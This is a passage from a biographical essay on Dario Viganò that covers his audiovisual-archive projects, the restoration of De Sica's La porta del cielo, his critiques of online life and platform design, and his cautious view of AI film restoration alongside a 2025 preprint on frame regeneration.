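UniNettuno, the online university where Viganò is a professor of cinema and a dean, set up a research centre called CAST (Catholicism and Audiovisual Studies) in the academic year 2020–2021. According to UNINETTUNO's *CAST*, the centre is meant to build an international network of universities and to work with the film and television industry. Viganò has been its president since 2021, with della Maggiore as director.

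Fondazione MAC, the foundation for the audiovisual memory of Catholicism, followed in 2023, with Viganò as president. On 2 May, Francis sent it a message that referred to his interview with Viganò. He wrote that the Church had already lost a major part of the audiovisual record of its nineteenth- and twentieth-century history through neglect and a lack of money and skills (Glatz, 2023, *Church must protect its huge audiovisual archives, media assets, pope says*). MAC is an Italian foundation, not the central Vatican archive that Francis had described.

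The scientific committee named by the Holy See Press Office (2023) includes the head of the Vatican's Archive and Library, the president of the Cinecittà studios, and the film historians Elena Mosconi and Tomaso Subini. In 2018, Subini and della Maggiore attacked the "reassuring syntheses" of the older scholarship, and Viganò deserves credit for now working with both of them.

One of MAC's first projects was a census of film and other audiovisual sources on the twentieth-century Jubilees, or Holy Years. MAC has since launched a Digital Library. In Paoline's *A Digital Library Dedicated to the Audiovisual History of the Church*, Viganò said it was for "scholars and the curious".

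In June 2024 he also became editorial director at the Centro Sperimentale di Cinematografia, where he had been responsible for publishing until 2012. He devised an issue of its journal *Bianco e Nero* on the actor and director Carmelo Bene, according to CinemaItaliano.info's *Festa del Cinema di Roma 19*. It is uncertain whether he is still editorial director.

### Restoring *La porta del cielo*

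CAST's best-documented project is the restoration of *La porta del cielo* ("The Gate of Heaven"), which De Sica directed from a script he wrote with Cesare Zavattini and others. The film follows a trainload of sick pilgrims from Rome to the shrine at Loreto. De Sica shot it during the German occupation of Rome, and the Holy See took part in the production. *Vittorio De Sica e La porta del cielo* (Bonaccorso, 2020) describes how the crew recreated the pilgrimage inside the basilica of St Paul Outside the Walls. De Sica's son Christian has said that the work was a lifeline for many actors and several Jewish families.

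The original negatives were lost, and the remaining copies had poor pictures and unintelligible sound. An earlier restoration, shown at the Venice festival in 1966, had not solved these problems, according to UNINETTUNO's *The Gates of Heaven* (2022).

Archivists then have to catalogue the material by establishing what each reel is, when it dates from, who holds it and who owns the rights. Sources can disagree even about the date. UNINETTUNO says that cinemas first showed *La porta del cielo* on 22 December 1944, while Il Cinema Ritrovato gives 15 February 1945.

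The Cineteca Nazionale, the state film archive, had the film's reels, but Azione Cattolica, the Catholic lay movement, owned the rights. CAST brought the two together with Azione Cattolica's historical institute, and the partners found sponsors. In April 2022 Azione Cattolica signed an agreement with the archive's parent body and a cultural association to restore the film.

In a conventional digital restoration, technicians scan the film frame by frame, compare the surviving copies, and remove dirt, scratches and flicker. They treat the soundtrack separately. They can bring out faint detail but can't recover what no copy contains, a limit that Viganò later tested in an experiment with AI. The Cinecittà laboratory restored *La porta del cielo* in 4K, a resolution roughly 4,000 pixels across.

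The Rome Film Fest showed De Sica's restored film on 16 and 17 October 2022. Matteo Ceccarelli made a documentary, *Argento puro* ("Pure Silver"), about the film and its restoration, and a Roman sales agent offered the two together at the Cannes film market in 2024, as Cineuropa's *TVCO adquiere los derechos internacionales de la versión restaurada* reported. That article wrongly calls De Sica's film "unreleased", which suggests how thoroughly people had forgotten it.

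Accounts of Viganò's role in the restoration differ. The university's press office attributes an "impeccable" operation to his and della Maggiore's painstaking work, and Jubilee 2025's *On Sunday 14 April at the Cinema delle Provincie* (2024), which announced a later screening in Rome, calls him the curator of the restoration. CSC (2022), the film archive's parent body, credits the restoration to the archive and the cultural association, and says CAST "promoted" it. CSC's account is more precise, and the university itself describes CAST's part as promotion and coordination. Viganò's contribution was to get the owner of the reels, the owner of the rights and the funders to agree, which nobody had managed in the decades since the Venice screening.

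## What he says about digital media and artificial intelligence

Viganò has written far more about online life than about artificial intelligence. His books on the internet are for general readers and share the idea that a connection between people is not yet a relationship. His fullest known statement on AI is a 2023 talk on restoring old recordings.

### Connected and alone

The subtitle of *Connessi e solitari* (2017) ("Connected and Solitary") translates as "What Online Life Deprives Us Of". Most of the answer is in the title, which is that people can be in constant touch and still be alone. The psychologist Sherry Turkle had already made the best-known case for this idea in *Alone Together* (2011). She argued that people like messages because they can control them, and then lose practice at conversation, which they can't control.

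But the evidence on loneliness is mixed. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported that new internet users became somewhat lonelier the more they went online. When they followed up three years later, the effect had faded. In a second group, sociable people with plenty of support did better the more they used the internet, while shy people with little support did worse. If that is right, whether online life makes people lonelier depends on how much company they had to begin with.

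Viganò published the book while he was moving the Vatican's journalists towards a website, podcasts and mobile phones. A publisher can, without hypocrisy, think people spend too much time online and still need to reach them there. But the move points to a gap in the book's argument. Someone alone with a shortwave radio is also connected and solitary, so the internet can't fully explain why people are both.

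In *Testimoni e influencer* (2020) ("Witnesses and Influencers") he turned from loneliness to the Church's authority on social media. In Catholic usage a witness is someone whose life bears out what he preaches. Paul VI wrote in 1975 that modern people listen more willingly to witnesses than to teachers. An influencer's authority depends instead on a large, visible follower count. Viganò had already used the idea of the witness in 2017, when he said people believe Francis because of how he lives.

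The contrast is appealing but hard to apply, because whether someone is a witness depends on his character, which is difficult to judge from a screen. Influencers, too, often gain their followers' trust by appearing to show their lives. A Catholic who watches the pope on a phone sees only the pictures somebody chose to send out. Two years earlier, the blurred photograph of Benedict XVI's letter had shown how much such a picture can mislead.

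*The Digital World in Fratelli Tutti. A Change of Perspective* (Viganò, 2021) gave the argument a theological basis. *Fratelli tutti* is Francis's encyclical of October 2020 on human fraternity. Viganò credits it with a "paradigm shift" away from two common views of the digital world. The "irenic" view is that technology will bring people together, and the instrumental view is that technology is a tool whose effects depend on the user. In Viganò's reading, Francis starts from an account of what a human being is, particularly personalism, the view that people become themselves through relationships with others.

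The encyclical gives a reason for starting there. Francis wrote that digital relationships lack the gestures, facial expressions, silences and even the smells of a real meeting. If people need these to know one another, the medium matters whatever they use it for.

"Paradigm shift" is probably too strong, because John Paul II had already gone beyond an instrumental view in 1990, when he wrote that the media create a new culture and that using them merely to spread the Christian message was not enough. Personalism is also an imprecise guide to particular technologies. It explains why a dinner is better than a video call, but not why a video call with one's mother might be better than an hour of short clips from strangers.

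Viganò's next book, *L'illusione di un mondo interconnesso* ("The Illusion of an Interconnected World"), dates from 2021 or 2022. In his English article *“Being connected” does not mean “being community”*, which recommends the book for further study, he adds that connected people do not necessarily perform better. He says they need an honest mind, free from "subservience to dictators or overlords", that can tell what is interesting from what is garbage. He connects this with the Catholic teaching that reason can discover universal values in human nature.

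He takes the phrase about garbage from the American media scholar Jay David Bolter, whose argument only partly supports his own. In *The Digital Plenitude* (2019), Bolter argued that modern culture no longer has a shared ranking of what is worth reading or watching. Honest people can still sort the material for themselves, but they will sort it differently, and universal moral values won't settle most of their disagreements.

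In *Social media come imprese coloniali*, the media scholar Tiziano Bonini (2022) raised a different objection, that Italian journalists and essayists often stop at a conservative, moralistic critique of digital media and lose sight of the economic, political and environmental problems. He was responding to a journalist's book about distraction, not to Viganò. But his complaint fits Viganò's emphasis on the honest mind rather well, because careful users may waste less of their own time, but they don't change how a platform makes its money.

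### Platforms and democracy

In June 2026 Viganò partly answered this objection while speaking at an event for the thirtieth anniversary of Headline Giornalisti, held at the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Italy's parliament. According to AgenSIR's *Comunicazione* (2026), he said the crisis of communication lies in the design of the places where people talk, not in people talking too little. He said this design increasingly serves to extract behaviour, steer attention and maximise engagement. He thought these places should produce understanding, bring people into contact with one another and give them a common world.

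"Extracting behaviour" presumably means recording what people click on and how long they linger, then using the records to predict what will hold their attention and to sell advertising. This criticism of how platforms work goes beyond the earlier advice about the user's state of mind.

He then said that the quality of a democracy now depends partly on the quality of the communication infrastructure it accepts. He argued that culture narrows if this infrastructure rewards only reaction, profiling and instant agreement, but that if it again makes room for argument, listening and refutation, communication becomes how a society decides what it can still become.

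It is a reasonable ideal, but the evidence for his causal claim is weaker than he made it sound. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmically ordered one. After three months those users had spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge and polarisation had not measurably changed. Three months is short, and the experiment could not test what happens when a whole country changes its feeds, but it suggests that a design can hold attention very well without much effect on political opinion. Viganò also named no company in the remarks that AgenSIR quoted, and proposed no law or other remedy, so Bonini's complaint is still partly justified.

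He did not mention AI either. Platforms rank posts with machine-learning systems, so his criticism applies to one use of AI. But he was talking about what the platforms are for, and his criticism would still hold if people ranked the posts by hand.

### A news report from 1983

On 17 November 2023 Viganò spoke about AI and film restoration near Milan, at the annual conference of HD Forum Italia, a television industry association. He spoke as president of Fondazione MAC, which had tested AI restoration with Filippo Genovese of Morgana Studio on a news report from a 1983 regional television bulletin. Fondazione MAC's *Rassegna stampa* (2023), a collection of press coverage, quotes the talk at length.

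The result looked very different from the original. Viganò said that in close-ups, the eyes and mouths had changed enough to alter people's expressions. He called this "a sort of 'perceptual restoration'", meaning that it looks convincing but departs from what the camera recorded. He said AI relies on a statistical model that has learned by itself and can add information the recording lacks. He added that nobody could fully control that process, at least with the knowledge available then.

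If a restorer enlarges a face in the old recording from 20 by 20 pixels to 80 by 80, the face goes from 400 pixels to 6,400. That is 16 pixels for every one the camera recorded, and a model may have to add the missing detail. A face in a close-up is larger, but the same arithmetic applies to an eye or a mouth.

Conventional enlargement fills the new pixels by blending neighbouring ones, which gives a soft picture with very little invented detail. To build an AI model for enlarging pictures, developers typically shrink sharp pictures and train the model to turn the small versions back into the sharp ones. The model learns what eyes and mouths usually look like, and uses those patterns when it enlarges a face that was not in its training data.

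Many different sharp faces shrink to almost the same small one, which makes the original hard to recover. If the corner of a mouth rises by two pixels in the large picture, it rises by only half a pixel in the small one, where noise on an old tape can easily hide it. Whether the model then produces a faint smile or a neutral mouth depends on the faces in its training data. Neighbouring video frames can supply some real extra detail because the face moves slightly between them, but where they don't, the added detail is a guess.

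Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but this part of Viganò's explanation still holds. A better model's guesses will be right more often, but they can't establish whether a particular person was smiling in 1983 if the tape doesn't show it.

Like Francis that May, Viganò said that the Church had already lost much of its audiovisual record. He advised it to start by surveying what survives and to check the condition of each analogue item before choosing a treatment. Several outlets made him sound more enthusiastic about AI than he was in the talk. One of them, Affari Italiani, reported that he had called for a survey carried out with AI, but nothing in the quotations supports that.

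Viganò prefers conventional restoration wherever possible, according to Vatican News's paraphrase, which fits the rest of what he said. The same report describes AI as a solution only in particular cases, perhaps to avoid the total loss of a recording. His quoted remarks are even more tentative. He said AI "could" be the only way to prevent a loss, but that people should regard the result as a new work, or an artefact, to the extent that it departs from the content restored.

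These last two points are in tension. If the AI version is a new work, making it doesn't save the old one. An archive can save a decaying tape without AI by making a good copy before the tape becomes unplayable. AI becomes useful afterwards, when the copy is too damaged to watch. Viganò's position makes most sense as advice about what to do then, when the choice may be between an unreliable version and nothing that people can follow.

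Every restoration changes something, and "to the extent that" also leaves open how much change makes a new work. It would be sensible for archives to keep the untouched scan, catalogue the AI version separately and label it. That seems to follow from his view, though he didn't say so in the published quotations.

### Is a plausible picture good enough?

Andreose, Lis and Toniato (2025) take a much more relaxed view of invented images in *Plausibility is All You Need*, a preprint whose lead author is at the University of Bologna. They argue that the viewer's continuous experience is what matters in a moving picture, so a restored frame needn't reproduce a lost one as long as it looks as if it could have been there.

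They tested this on 19 seconds of *The Rival Sculptors*, an American short film of 1911 with scratches, missing frames and irregular motion. They cut out the unusable frames and used two open-source programs, RIFE and FILM, to generate replacements. Each program predicts the movement across a gap from the surviving frames on either side. This differs from enlarging a face because it adds whole frames rather than detail within a frame.

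The number of missing frames mattered less than the researchers had expected. Reconstruction failed completely for some short gaps and worked well for some longer ones, depending mostly on how predictable the movement was. Smooth movement in one direction usually came out well. Erratic gestures left ghostly double edges, and in one frame the protagonist's face became unrecognisable while an arm and a heel seemed to turn liquid. RIFE gave steadier movement but blurred fine detail, while FILM kept more of the grain but sometimes bent shapes, and the best results came from combining the two.

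When whole fragments were missing and nobody knew how many frames had been lost, the programs produced smooth movement that didn't fit the story. Andreose and colleagues treat this as the limit of their method.

They judged the results by eye, partly by watching whether the sequence held together at normal speed. A viewer will notice a melting arm this way, but not a natural-looking face with the wrong expression, which is what Viganò reported from the 1983 tape. Checking for plausibility is therefore a weak safeguard against the convincing errors that matter most to a historian. A useful further test would be to remove some undamaged frames, generate replacements and measure how far they differ from the originals.

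The researchers say that a reconstruction must not distort the historical context or misrepresent the filmmakers' intent. They favour disclosing what a machine has generated, which they think need not spoil the viewing, and they chose open-source tools so that others could inspect and repeat each step. This partly meets Viganò's worry about control, since a later restorer could see which frames are new, though not why the model drew a mouth in one position rather than another.

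The two sides are closer than the preprint's title suggests. Andreose and colleagues prefer the word "regeneration" to "restoration" because they accept that the lost material cannot be recovered, and Viganò's term "new work" implies much the same. Andreose and colleagues also compare AI to translation, which gives access to a work without being presented as the original. Viganò had once used translation to explain how a director turns a gospel into a film, so he would have little reason to object to the comparison in principle.

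Viganò and the preprint differ mainly over what an archive is for. The preprint ends by claiming that what matters in preservation is "not what is real, but what feels alive". That is defensible for a public screening of a silent comedy or drama, if the audience knows what it is watching. Viganò has the stronger argument for news footage or film of a pope, because those recordings are valuable for showing how real people looked and behaved.

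His caution also seems right about the preprint's most ambitious idea, "living archives" that periodically regenerate their collections as technology changes. This does little harm if each new version is made from the untouched scan, but a version made from the previous one would treat its invented details as evidence and add more based on them.

### Leo XIV and the limits of the record

The Vatican has said much more about AI since Viganò's talk. In a text that the Holy See Press Office published on 24 January 2026, Leo XIV warned about systems that simulate human faces, voices, empathy and friendship. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, also deals with AI. *L'IA secondo la Chiesa*, Famiglia Cristiana's interview with a Vatican official, highlights the risks of delegating decisions to machines, the opportunities for medicine and the need to keep humans in control.

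These are the pope's views, and it would be a mistake to read them into a talk about a 1983 news tape. Searches found no statement by Viganò about the encyclical, nothing from 2025 or 2026 in which he discusses AI by name, and nothing from him on AI safety, catastrophic risk or regulation. He may have discussed those last three subjects somewhere harder to search, such as a lecture, but his position on them is unknown.
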